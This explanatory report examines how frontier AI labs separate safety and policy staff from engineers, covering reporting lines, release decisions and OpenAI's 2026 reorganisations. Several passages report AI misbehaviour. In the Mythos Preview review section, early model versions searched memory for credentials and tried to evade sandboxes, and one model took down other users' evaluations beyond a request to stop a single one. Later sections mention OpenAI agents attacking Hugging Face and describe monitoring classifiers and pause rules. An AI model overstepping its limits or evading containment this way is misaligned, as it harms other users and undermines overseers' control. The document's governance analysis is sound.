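# Separating safety and policy staff from engineers in frontier AI labs

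## What does it mean to separate safety and policy staff from engineers?

A frontier AI lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Its engineers build, train and deploy the models and the products that run on them. Its safety staff mainly assess or reduce the risks of those models, and its policy staff write the lab's rules and public commitments or deal with governments. Separation is any arrangement that gives safety or policy staff a different reporting line, location, information channel, decision process or reward system from the engineers.

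The arrangement matters because safety and policy staff learn much of what they know about a model from engineers, while the engineers and their managers usually want to release it. A lab therefore has to decide how closely the staff who may object to the work should be involved in it.

### The people involved

Engineers, in this broad sense, include capability researchers, who look for ways to make models more capable, and the people who train models and turn them into products.

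Safety staff do several different jobs. Alignment researchers study whether a model pursues the aims its developers intend, and how to train it to do so. Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, and dangerous tendencies, such as deceiving users. Safeguards engineers build protections such as filters that catch harmful requests and monitoring that flags suspicious behaviour.

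Among policy staff, policy researchers work out which rules a lab should follow and what evidence should trigger them. Government-affairs staff deal with legislators, regulators and officials. Compliance staff check the lab's conduct against the law and against its own published commitments.

In practice, one team can do safety, policy and engineering work. In an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) described "platform safety teams" that define its usage policies, monitor how people use its models, take enforcement action and pass the lessons to safety teams working earlier in development. Writing a usage policy is policy work and running a monitoring system is largely engineering, but teams with "safety" in their name did both.

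### From training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's path into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. Anthropic described more fully who does what in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and known risks.

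Engineers first train the model on a very large amount of data (pretraining), then shape its behaviour with further training (post-training). They save snapshots of the model throughout. Evaluators test these snapshots, while alignment researchers search the training records for cheating and other unwanted behaviour by the model. Policy staff influence training mainly through rules they wrote beforehand.

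Internal use begins when the lab's employees start working with the model, often with access to company code and computers. Anthropic used to allow this as soon as a snapshot looked ready on the tests run during training, according to its *System Card* (2026). For Mythos Preview, it added a 24-hour window in which staff from alignment, interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and security ran roughly a dozen sets of checks. Research leadership then reviewed a single recommendation and lifted the block on internal use.

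Before release, safeguards engineers add protections to the model, outside testers may examine it, and policy and compliance staff finalize the terms of use and the documents the lab must give regulators or the public. The lab's leaders then decide who gets access. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity, and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules on severe risks, did not require that restriction.

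The 24-hour review also shows that staff can lack knowledge for reasons other than organisational distance. The reviewers were insiders with the relevant skills, and they recommended going ahead. Anthropic later reported that they had missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only when employees used the model under monitoring. Early versions had searched computer memory for credentials and tried to get around the sandboxes confining them. When a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation, it took down every other user's similar evaluations.

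Anthropic explained that its automated auditing tool could not convincingly imitate very long working sessions, that the small test group saw fewer kinds of use than the whole company would, and that a one-day limit focused attention on blatant failures. Restricting access made the test safer but less informative. This is the lab's own account, but it is more believable than a claim of success would be because the lab is reporting a shortcoming in its own process.

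### Five dimensions of separation

A safety team's separation from engineers has at least five parts, and a lab can set each of them differently, though people often describe a team as simply separate or integrated.

The reporting line is the chain of managers who set a person's priorities, pay and promotion. News about labs tends to focus on reporting lines. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that an executive over both research and safety would replace the company's head of safety. A month later, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this. Even if the facts of such a change were settled, they would not show what the affected staff can read or stop.

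Place of work covers where people sit and whose daily meetings they attend. Embedding means having safety or policy staff work day to day inside an engineering team, whoever they report to.

Access to information means which code, training records, models and conversations a person can reach, and someone who works inside a lab may still have little of it. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors", evaluators working with access inside the lab. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) quoted Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that none of them could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the organisations seemed free to talk to employees. Apollo Research, one of the four, said its assessors must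 involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, and its head of frontier assurances described the access to sensitive tools and models as deep. Both descriptions can be true, because an assessor may run a model freely and still not hear what its builders worry about.

A decision right is formal authority to approve, delay or stop a training run or a release. Advice is not a decision right, however senior the adviser. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group (SAG) recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The framework describes the group's members as OpenAI leaders from several functions, while OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness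 Framework* calls them "internal safety leaders". Under either description, the group has no decision right, because leadership can reject its recommendations.

Rewards are pay, bonuses, promotion and shares. Banks have addressed how to reward staff who check others' work more explicitly than AI labs have. The Financial Stability Forum's *FSF Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* (2009), which financial authorities drew up after the crisis that began in 2007, call on banks to pay risk-control staff independently of the business areas they oversee. The reasoning is that pay tied to short-term results compromises these staff's independence, while pay that is too low drives away good people and weakens the authority of those who stay. Where a lab pays everyone partly in company shares, a separate bonus scheme for safety staff would not stop their savings from rising and falling with the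 success of the models they assess.

Staff can be separated from engineers on one of these dimensions but not another. For example, a hypothetical lab might employ an evaluator who sits with the training team but reports to the general counsel, the company's chief lawyer. It might also have an alignment researcher in another city and a compliance officer on the legal floor.

| Dimension | Evaluator | Alignment researcher | Compliance officer |
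|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Distant: general counsel | Close: head of research | Distant: general counsel |
| Place of work | Close: sits with the training team | Distant: another city | Distant: legal floor |
| Access to information | Close: training records and team chat | Close: code and model, but little of the team's talk | Distant: a written summary before launch |
| Decision rights | None: may only advise | Shares in decisions about training methods | Separate: must sign before release |
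| Rewards | Close: bonus depends on launching on time | Close: same scheme as other researchers | Distant: fixed salary |

The evaluator looks independent on an organisation chart because they report to the general counsel and not to the engineers, but the evaluator's bonus undoes much of that independence. The compliance officer can stop a release but sees only a summary written by somebody else, so the person with the strongest power to object knows the least about the model. Moving the compliance officer's desk would not help much unless the officer also got access to the underlying information.

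The same mixture occurs in real institutions. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, part of a study of the Space Shuttle's flight software, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. A checking team is technically independent if its members did not help build the system and form their own view of it. It is managerially independent if it sits outside the organisation that builds the system and itself chooses what to test, how and when. It is financially independent if someone outside that organisation controls its budget. The safety and quality office at NASA's Johnson Space Center had managerial independence because it reported to the centre's director and not to the Shuttle programme. But the Shuttle programme provided part of its money for this work, and the study's committee concluded that the office was not financially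 independent.

### Line functions, staff functions and two managers

Part of this subject is covered by an older distinction in management writing between line and staff functions. Line functions produce and deliver what an organisation exists to provide, and their managers give orders about that work. Staff functions advise, support or check the line but normally cannot command it. "Staff" here means a kind of unit, not employees in general. In a lab, training and product teams are line functions, while government affairs and compliance are staff functions. Safeguards teams are hard to classify this way because a filter that runs on every request is part of the delivered product.

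The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international association, draws a similar distinction in its Three Lines Model, a scheme for dividing risk work. Its position paper on the model separates roles that deliver products from roles that provide expertise, monitoring and challenge in managing risk. One team, or even one person, may hold both kinds of role. Those who deliver the product remain responsible for managing risk, whatever specialists the company hires. In a lab, this would mean that engineers remain responsible for the safety of what they build even when there is a safety team.

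Matrix reporting gives one employee two managers. An evaluator might take daily tasks from the head of training, while the head of safety decides their pay and promotion. Internal audit often has a similar arrangement. The Institute of Internal Auditors wants the chief audit executive to answer primarily to the board, but allows a second reporting line to senior management for administrative purposes. Matrix reporting protects an evaluator only if the manager outside the engineering team has real power over the evaluator's career. It does not protect them if the head of training writes their performance review and the head of safety merely signs it.

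### Independence is not isolation

Safety and policy staff are independent if they can reach and report unwelcome findings without the engineers' managers controlling their pay, careers or access. They are isolated if they lack contact with the engineers' work. Independence and isolation are easy to confuse because a lab can produce both by moving a team away from the engineers.

The IIA's paper states that "independence does not imply isolation". Under its conditions, an independent audit function needs accountability to the board, freedom from interference, and unfettered access to people, resources and data. The need for access requires some closeness to the people under review. By that standard, an auditor who cannot see the records is less independent, because the people under review decide what the auditor knows. The IIA replaced the paper in July 2026 with a new text in its *Statements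 of Position*, and repeated the warning against isolation a month later in *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026).

Separating checkers from developers can protect the checkers' judgement, but it can also leave them knowing too little about the system. The Shuttle software study describes both effects. Air Force representatives told its committee that the farther a checking team was from daily development, the longer its findings took to reach the developers. A team embedded with the developers gives faster feedback, but the committee warned that it faces peer pressure and may unconsciously approve a faulty group decision. These are experienced practitioners' observations, not measurements, and they concern software whose builders could specify in advance what it should do. Nobody can write so complete a specification for a large language model, which probably makes first-hand knowledge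 of the system more valuable to a checker.

Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020) argued in *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* that distance between developers and other staff in AI companies leaves both groups less informed. Staff who work at a distance from developers may forbid a system that the developers could have modified, or recommend one whose risks they do not understand. The paper extends this to people with technical training who did not help build the particular system, so hiring engineers into a distant policy team would not fully solve the problem. The developers never hear how their colleagues weigh profit, policy and social effects, and do not learn to bring those considerations into a design. The paper argues for these effects but does not measure them.

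Because the five dimensions vary separately, a lab can avoid part of the trade-off. It can keep a checker's pay and reporting line separate from the engineers while giving the checker access to the code, training records and internal chat. It probably can't avoid all of the trade-off, because engineers share much of what they know about a model in conversation, and regular conversation creates friendships and shared habits that make it harder to object.

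### Safety work that is itself engineering

"Safety against engineering" describes the work poorly, because reducing risk can mean building or changing the systems themselves. During the Mythos Preview review, Anthropic's staff replayed a week of real internal coding requests on the new model, which takes engineering skill and access to company systems. The company also changed the model's training several times in response to misbehaviour seen in internal use. OpenAI rebuilt its research systems with tighter sandboxes, virtual machines and network barriers after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

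Not every safety team is a watchdog. Readers of the newsletter Hyperdimensional debated this with its author after OpenAI disbanded Superalignment, a team that studied how to align and interpret very powerful models. The author had compared the team to a separate safety bureaucracy and favoured spreading safety work through the whole company. One reader objected that Superalignment was a research project, and that OpenAI's "trust and safety" team was closer to a watchdog. The author replied that Superalignment had seemed to regard the entire organisation as accountable to it. Neither offered inside evidence about how the team behaved, but the distinction between research teams and watchdogs holds either way.

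A watchdog team needs separation from engineers so that it can report bad news about a model its colleagues want to release. A research team needs separation mostly for time, so that the next launch doesn't pull it away from work that may take years. The main danger for a separate research team is that engineers never use its results.

Some people do both engineering and safety work, and a separate reporting line does little to make their judgment independent. A safeguards engineer who builds a filter and then certifies that it works is judging their own work, even if they report to the board. Under the IIA's model, internal auditors don't vouch for activities they were recently responsible for.

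## Where do safety and policy staff sit in the frontier labs, and how has that changed?

Frontier labs publish more about who approves a release than about who manages the people assessing it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have each issued a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities the lab tests its models for and how it will respond if it finds them. These frameworks rarely cover reporting lines. Most public information about reporting lines comes from leaked memos, press reports and statements labs make after someone leaves, and most of it concerns OpenAI.

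### Five labs compared

OpenAI places its safety teams inside its research organisation. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reports that a July memo from chief research officer Mark Chen, seen by Wired, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who received the new title of vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, the interim head of safety systems, reports to Glaese. Glaese reports to Chen, according to a critical newsletter article, *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*.

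At Anthropic, the chief executive shares the release decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the 2025 version of that policy, the two must inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before a release. The trust elects some of Anthropic's directors, and its members have no financial stake in the company. In 2024 Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer, so one of the two people who approve a release also helps lead the research.

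Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, a technical group that tests models for abilities such as hacking, also belonged to the policy organisation under Jack Clark, another co-founder. In March 2026 the company announced that the team would join the Anthropic Institute, a new unit led by Clark that also studies AI's effects on society and the economy. The team therefore still answers to Clark rather than to the managers who train the models, but it is no longer in the same department as the staff who deal with governments.

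At Google DeepMind, committees such as the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council review plans for handling dangerous abilities, under the lab's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025. A general release then requires the appropriate committee to find the safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptably low. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, leaves the decision to unnamed senior decision-makers. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 assigns "risk owners" to particular dangers but does not say that anyone has the authority to hold back a release.

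The table gives each arrangement as of the date shown. Labs revise these documents often, and the release rules describe what the labs say they intend to do.

| Lab | Main safety and policy units | Heads report to | Who decides on release | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety systems teams; Safety Advisory Group (advisory only) | Head of safety to Glaese, then to Mark Chen | Chief executive or a person the chief executive designates; the board may reverse the decision | Release: April 2025, OpenAI. Reporting: July 2026, PYMNTS and *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* |
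| Anthropic | Alignment, interpretability and safeguards teams; Frontier Red Team | Frontier Red Team to Jack Clark; others not stated | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Release: 2025, Responsible Scaling Policy. Red team: March 2026, company announcement |
| Google DeepMind | AGI Safety Council; Responsibility and Safety Council | Not stated | The "appropriate" governance body | February 2025, Frontier Safety Framework |
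| Meta | Not stated | Not stated | Senior decision-makers, unnamed | February 2025, Frontier AI Framework |
| xAI | "Risk owners" for particular dangers | Not stated | Not stated | August 2025, Risk Management Framework |

None of these arrangements gives a veto to safety staff who are independent of research. Anthropic's formally comes closest because it requires a second signature, but a research leader has been the second signatory. Google DeepMind's councils could be more or less independent than Anthropic's arrangement, depending on who appoints them and who their members are.

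### The Safety Advisory Group's place in OpenAI's decisions

OpenAI set up the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) in December 2023 through its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a month after the board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman and then reinstated him. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, a news summary from the time, describes a hierarchy with the board at the top. A Preparedness team evaluated the models, and the SAG, whose members the chief executive appointed, reviewed that team's work.

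The April 2025 version of the framework describes the decision process in much more detail. Evaluators test whether a model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of ability in any of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical if it opens up a new kind of route with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

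The SAG then reads the test results and the evidence about safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for further evaluation of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or different release conditions. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk.

OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which OpenAI made explicit so that the group could not "filibuster" a launch by withholding its advice. Leadership appoints the chair and the members, who serve one-year terms, so the people whose decisions the SAG reviews also choose who sits on it.

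The SAG has more authority earlier in the process. It approves the threat models, which describe how a given ability could lead to severe harm, and evaluators design their tests around them. It can also ask for deeper testing of a model that may be near the Critical level. These powers let it influence which dangers the company looks for, but not stop a release once the company has found one.

OpenAI's board can overrule the chief executive. In September 2024 the company said that the board's Safety and Security Committee, along with the full board, had authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. The company's leadership briefs the committee on the safety evaluations of major models. The 2025 framework also lets the committee require reports from leadership, but its members still rely largely on the executives they oversee to learn about a model.

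Outsiders have little way to check how often OpenAI's leadership follows the advice of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG). OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but it does not promise to publish the SAG's recommendation. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information, so they could notice if leadership had overruled the group.

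Government-affairs staff have no role of their own in this procedure. Policy leaders could sit on the SAG, but the framework does not list the group's members.

### OpenAI's safety and policy teams, 2023 to 2025

At the end of 2023, OpenAI had three safety groups. Safety Systems dealt with models already in use, Preparedness assessed the most capable models under development, and Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, worked on future models more capable than people.

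OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. OpenAI announced it in 2023 with a pledge of 20% of the company's computing power, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* recounts, and dissolved it in May 2024 after both of its leaders left. One of them, Leike, wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." According to press reports at the time, the team never received the promised computing power, which is much of what such a team needs to do its work. If those reports are right, Superalignment had its own leaders but could not rely on its stated budget, so its separation was already weak in practice before OpenAI formally ended it.

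OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team that October and moved the team's work into other departments. The team had advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned and gave limits on what he could publish as one of his reasons. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. His account suggests that limits on what he could say in public were a bigger difficulty than getting leaders to agree with him.

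In September 2024 Altman announced a Mission Alignment team at OpenAI under Joshua Achiam. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that the company had dissolved the team and moved its seven employees to other teams. Achiam became "chief futurist".

OpenAI's Mission Alignment and Superalignment teams had different jobs, although The Next Web calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment. Platformer describes Mission Alignment as promoting the company's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Superalignment did technical research, and AGI Readiness did work close to policy research. Press counts of the "safety teams" that OpenAI has disbanded include all three. These counts show that separate teams at OpenAI tend not to last, but not that the company lost the same kind of check each time. In the hierarchy of December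 2023, Preparedness and the SAG reviewed new models, and Superalignment had no role in that review.

Preparedness changed more gradually. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, the first head of Preparedness, to research on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, announced in April 2025 that he had stepped down to do hands-on work on healthcare applications. A spokesperson then said that OpenAI had recently put all safety governance under its Safety Advisory Group, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal. Several teams now shared the preparedness work, including those responsible for evaluations and for safeguards.

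OpenAI therefore had one committee judge the evidence that teams across the company gathered. This can work if the committee receives everything the teams learn. But that spring, a former employee told a reporter that details of safety procedures were so compartmentalised that it was hard to tell what OpenAI had promised, whether it had kept the promise, or who was working on it. This is a single anonymous account, but it describes a failure that an organisation chart would not show.

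### The merger of safety and research in 2026

Safety at OpenAI probably came under the research chief before the widely reported merger. According to *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, the small website Intelligibberish's account of a report in The Information, Altman told staff earlier in 2026 that he would stop directly overseeing safety and security to concentrate on supply chains, data centres and raising capital. Safety went to Mark Chen, the research chief, and security to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder.

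This is second-hand evidence from a weak source. If it is accurate, the change mattered more for independence than the one in July. The head of safety could previously take a disagreement with research to a chief executive who oversaw both, but now had to take it to the head of research first.

In July, Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems at OpenAI since 2024, told staff that he was leaving. Mark Chen announced the new structure in a memo the same week. Heidecke had been responsible for model alignment and for testing models for dangerous abilities. His interim replacement now reports to Glaese, who reports to Chen. Glaese was already head of alignment, so OpenAI put safety under someone with a background in safety research, within a chain of managers who mainly build models.

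Mark Chen gave two reasons for the merger. According to PYMNTS, he wrote in the memo that OpenAI was training models much faster and that release cycles were much shorter, which made safety work harder to coordinate than ever. He also told Wired that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

A separate safety team that receives a nearly finished model shortly before launch can test it and ask for filters, but it has little time to ask for different training. A team inside research can raise a problem while the engineers are still choosing the training data and rewards, when changing course is easier. Faster releases increase this advantage because they leave less time between finishing a model and launching it.

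Critics answer, according to The Next Web, that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product. In their view, that leverage comes from a separate head, budget and source of authority. A separate head can represent safety where executives settle disputes, and a separate budget prevents research managers from moving safety staff onto the next launch when time is short. A team without these has to persuade the managers whose schedule it wants to interrupt. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* similarly treats the structure as more important than the number of safety leaders who have left.

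Mark Chen's argument is mostly about when safety staff get involved and how much they can shape, while the critics focus on what happens when safety staff and engineers still disagree at the end. A merger could give safety staff an earlier and larger role but make those final disagreements harder to handle well. OpenAI could also have involved safety staff early in training without changing whom they report to. Neither the memo nor the statement, as the press reported them, explains why the reporting line had to change too.

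The merger was also part of a wider turnover of executives before an expected stock market listing. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed the departures of the chief revenue officer, the former chief operating officer and the head of ethics, among others. An unnamed source told Axios that OpenAI was clearing out underperforming leaders and should have done so long before. Agarwal, who chaired the SAG in 2025, left in July. Axios also cited a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were going through a messy reorganisation. Turnover can weaken safety work wherever the staff sit in the organisation, because people who leave take with them their knowledge of past decisions and the reasons for them.

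### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), senior staff in existing teams took over the work by subject, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, moved to studying the implications of AI that improves itself.

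An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web and ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026) that the company had not disbanded the team, and pointed to "strong research leaders" for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all of whom report to Jain. The Next Web added the denial to its article and admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. At that point, the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

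The two accounts differ less than their headlines suggest. Both say that specialists lead the work on each type of risk, but they disagree about whether those specialists still form a team. OpenAI's statement names Jain as their shared manager, which supports the view that someone can still bring their findings together. But it does not name a head of Preparedness, and Jain also runs the rest of safety systems. On the public evidence, the work continues under a common manager, but there is probably no longer a leader responsible only for catastrophic risk.

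That post matters because the risks interact. OpenAI warns in its own framework that a model with strong hacking skills and the ability to act for long periods without direction might get around the sandboxes and monitoring that keep every other risk in check. A cyber specialist might rate such a model by the harm it could do to outside targets, while a biology specialist might assume that the monitoring works. Under the reported arrangement, it falls to Jain or the SAG to notice that the hacking skills found in the first assessment could defeat the monitoring assumed in the second.

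Brockman said OpenAI was restructuring because its progress called for more robust safeguards, and that the change would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. Mark Chen made a similar argument for the July merger. Brockman's explanation seems to conflict with the spokesperson's denial, which stressed that the team still existed. Both statements could be true if OpenAI kept the team's name and function but changed how it was organised.

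The Next Web gives arguments for and against the change. A central risk team's warnings can be filed and forgotten, and the people who write its assessments may not be the people closest to the models. Placing biology and cyber specialists in the teams that build the systems puts analysis next to the engineering. The drawback, according to the article, is that no named team is responsible for judging when a model has become too dangerous, so regulators, reporters and employees cannot hold one to account.

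The timing of the 2026 change attracted attention because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face earlier in July. The Next Web cautions that the order of events does not prove a connection. OpenAI's spokesperson had already described preparedness as a job for several teams in April 2025, so the 2026 change looks more like a return to that arrangement, after a few months with a dedicated head, than a sudden reaction to the attack.

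### What is known to have changed in practice

The reorganisations changed titles and reporting lines but, as far as the public record shows, not who decides on a release. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, and called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. This left the April 2025 release procedure in place.

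Under the framework, the SAG is responsible for overseeing the rules in partnership with the leader of the safety organisation. Since the July merger, that leader has worked under research managers and so is less independent of the people who build the models, although no rule changed.

OpenAI held back work in the weeks after the merger. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also stopped models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, and let individual workloads resume after checking them. OpenAI said the tighter security had brought significant costs and delays to its frontier research.

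These pauses are evidence against the claim that a safety function inside research cannot slow anything down. The evidence is weaker because, as The Next Web pointed out, OpenAI had not said who made the decision. Safety staff may have pushed for the pause against resistance, or executives may have ordered it after a public attack, when lawmakers were already asking questions. If executives ordered it, the pause would show little about what safety staff can achieve without outside scrutiny.

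It is also unclear whether the pauses met OpenAI's written rules. If a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, the April 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August OpenAI said that its coming model Astra might have reached that level. It let some Astra training and evaluations continue in environments that met its new security requirements, while many others stayed paused. OpenAI may regard those requirements as the standard in the framework. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company was also rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds. OpenAI presented this as part of a wider tightening of standards and not only as a response to Hugging Face.

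The clearest change in daily work is at OpenAI, where safety, security and research staff now respond to automated alerts about models. Programs called classifiers monitor a model while it uses tools and sort its activity into normal or suspicious. Automated investigators then examine whatever the classifiers flag, looking for signs such as unauthorised access or data theft. When a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

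Under the alert rule, uncertainty is enough to justify a pause, and anyone who wants the activity to continue has to show that the alarm was mistaken. The release procedure has no such default in favour of stopping, so a worried safety team has to persuade the chief executive. The alert rule covers tool-using training and evaluations for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI extended it to all use of Astra with tools after August 7.

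Sending the alert to all three groups at once also means that no team has to wait for another to pass on the news. Help Net Security's description of the rule does not cover what happens when the groups disagree about whether an alert is false. The description also comes from OpenAI, which has given no figures on how often staff have paused a run.

OpenAI has since proposed moving formal review earlier, from release to training. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a lab should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict, and said it was still working on a framework to turn the practice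 into rules. If it does so, safety staff will have a formal reason to examine a run while engineers can still change it, which is the early influence Mark Chen promised in July.

In November OpenAI described a different main safeguard for each of its three review stages. During research, it confines models to sandboxes. During internal deployment, it tests their alignment and closely monitors their behavior when employees use them. For external deployment, it adds protections against misuse and misalignment on a large scale. The SAG may take part in the safety reviews between stages, and the board's committee oversees the process.

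The word "may" makes the SAG's role at each stage discretionary. That could be a sensible way to save the SAG's time, because the stages cover many models and the SAG exists for the most severe risks. But the people who decide which models go to the SAG therefore control part of its influence, and after the merger some of them probably work in the research organisation.

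## Why do groups kept apart come to hold different assumptions?

People who approve releases at frontier labs rely mostly on other people's reports. Those reports rest on assumptions about the model, the tests and the safeguards, and the staff who write them may make different assumptions from the staff who built the system. Two groups have diverging assumptions when they hold different beliefs about the same system and neither group knows that they differ. An open disagreement is easier to deal with because both groups know they disagree.

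The classic research on how such differences arise comes from manufacturers, engineering offices and NASA, so applying it to AI labs involves some guesswork.

### Specialisation

Companies divide work so that each department can become good at its own part. In *Organization and environment*, Lawrence and Lorsch (1967) studied how this affects the departments in ten American firms, of which six made plastics, two made packaged foods and two made containers.

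Lawrence and Lorsch used "differentiation" to mean both the division of labour and the way managers in different departments come to think and feel differently about their work. *Lessons from Paul R. Lawrence and Jay W. Lorsch*, a blogger's digest of their ideas, lists four ways departments can differ: how closely they follow formal rules, whether they attend more to tasks or to relationships, how far ahead they look, and which goals they pursue. Lawrence and Lorsch used "integration" to mean how well the departments work together on what the firm has to do.

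Plastics makers faced the least predictable market of the three. The most successful of them had departments that differed sharply and coordinated well. Container makers sold a stable product to familiar customers, and the better performer among them did well with departments that were more alike. The finding suggests that a firm in an uncertain market should not try to make everyone think the same way, since a research chemist who thought like the factory staff would probably have been a worse researcher.

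A study of ten firms at one point in time cannot show that integration caused their success, because departments may also get on better when a firm is doing well. But like the plastics makers, a frontier lab often doesn't know what its next product will be able to do, so the comparison is still relevant in that respect.

Suppose a lab's evaluators test a snapshot of a model and find that it falls below a danger threshold. The engineers then train it for a few more days to improve its tone and formatting. Because they are working towards a launch date, they see this as a small final adjustment to the same model. The evaluators need a test result they can defend, so they consider it valid only for the snapshot they tested. Even if both groups are careful, they can say "the model passed" in the same meeting and mean different things.

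### Selective perception

People may also notice different things in identical information. For *Selective Perception* (1958), DeWitt Dearborn and Herbert Simon asked 23 executives from one large manufacturing company to read a long business-school case about a steel firm. Each executive then wrote down the problem that a new president of the firm should deal with first. They were supposed to take the viewpoint of the whole company.

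Five of the six sales executives named a sales problem, compared with five of the other 17 executives. Four of the five production executives named a problem with the firm's organisation, compared with four of the other 18. Dearborn and Simon concluded that years of pursuing a department's goals had taught the executives to pay more attention to some parts of a situation than others. The groups were so small that one or two different answers would have changed these proportions considerably.

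Later studies found a weaker effect or none. James Walsh's *Selectivity and selective perception* (1988) used managers' full work histories and several measures of how they handled an ill-defined problem, and found the managers less narrow than researchers had believed. Waller, Huber and Glick's *Functional background as a determinant of executives' selective perception* (1995) studied executives in the field rather than in a classroom, and found that their departmental experience had no effect on which changes they noticed in their organisations' environment.

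Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (1997) systematically repeated Dearborn and Simon's study and Walsh's study in *The selective perception of managers revisited*, and traced the conflicting results to differences in procedure. Managers perceived more broadly when researchers encouraged them to identify more problems, whereas Dearborn and Simon had asked for only one. Dearborn and Simon's result may therefore reflect which problem executives put first more than which problems they are able to see.

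Review forms and short meetings in a lab often ask for the main concern. If a model's score on a coding test jumps overnight, a capability researcher may credit a better training method, a security engineer may suspect that the model found the answers online, and a policy researcher may worry that the model is close to a threshold the lab has published. If each of them reports one explanation to their own manager, three accounts of the same event will circulate. Asking each person for several possible explanations would take little effort and, based on the evidence from Beyer and colleagues, would probably produce more overlap.

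### Distance

Specialists can correct each other's assumptions if they talk often enough. *Combining organisational and physical location to manage knowledge dissemination* (Allen, Tomlin and Hauptman, 2008) states that the probability of regular communication between two engineers falls with the inverse square of the distance between their workstations, so doubling the distance cuts the probability to a quarter. Earlier work by Thomas Allen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put the critical distance for weekly technical conversation at about 50 metres, which is shorter than many office floors.

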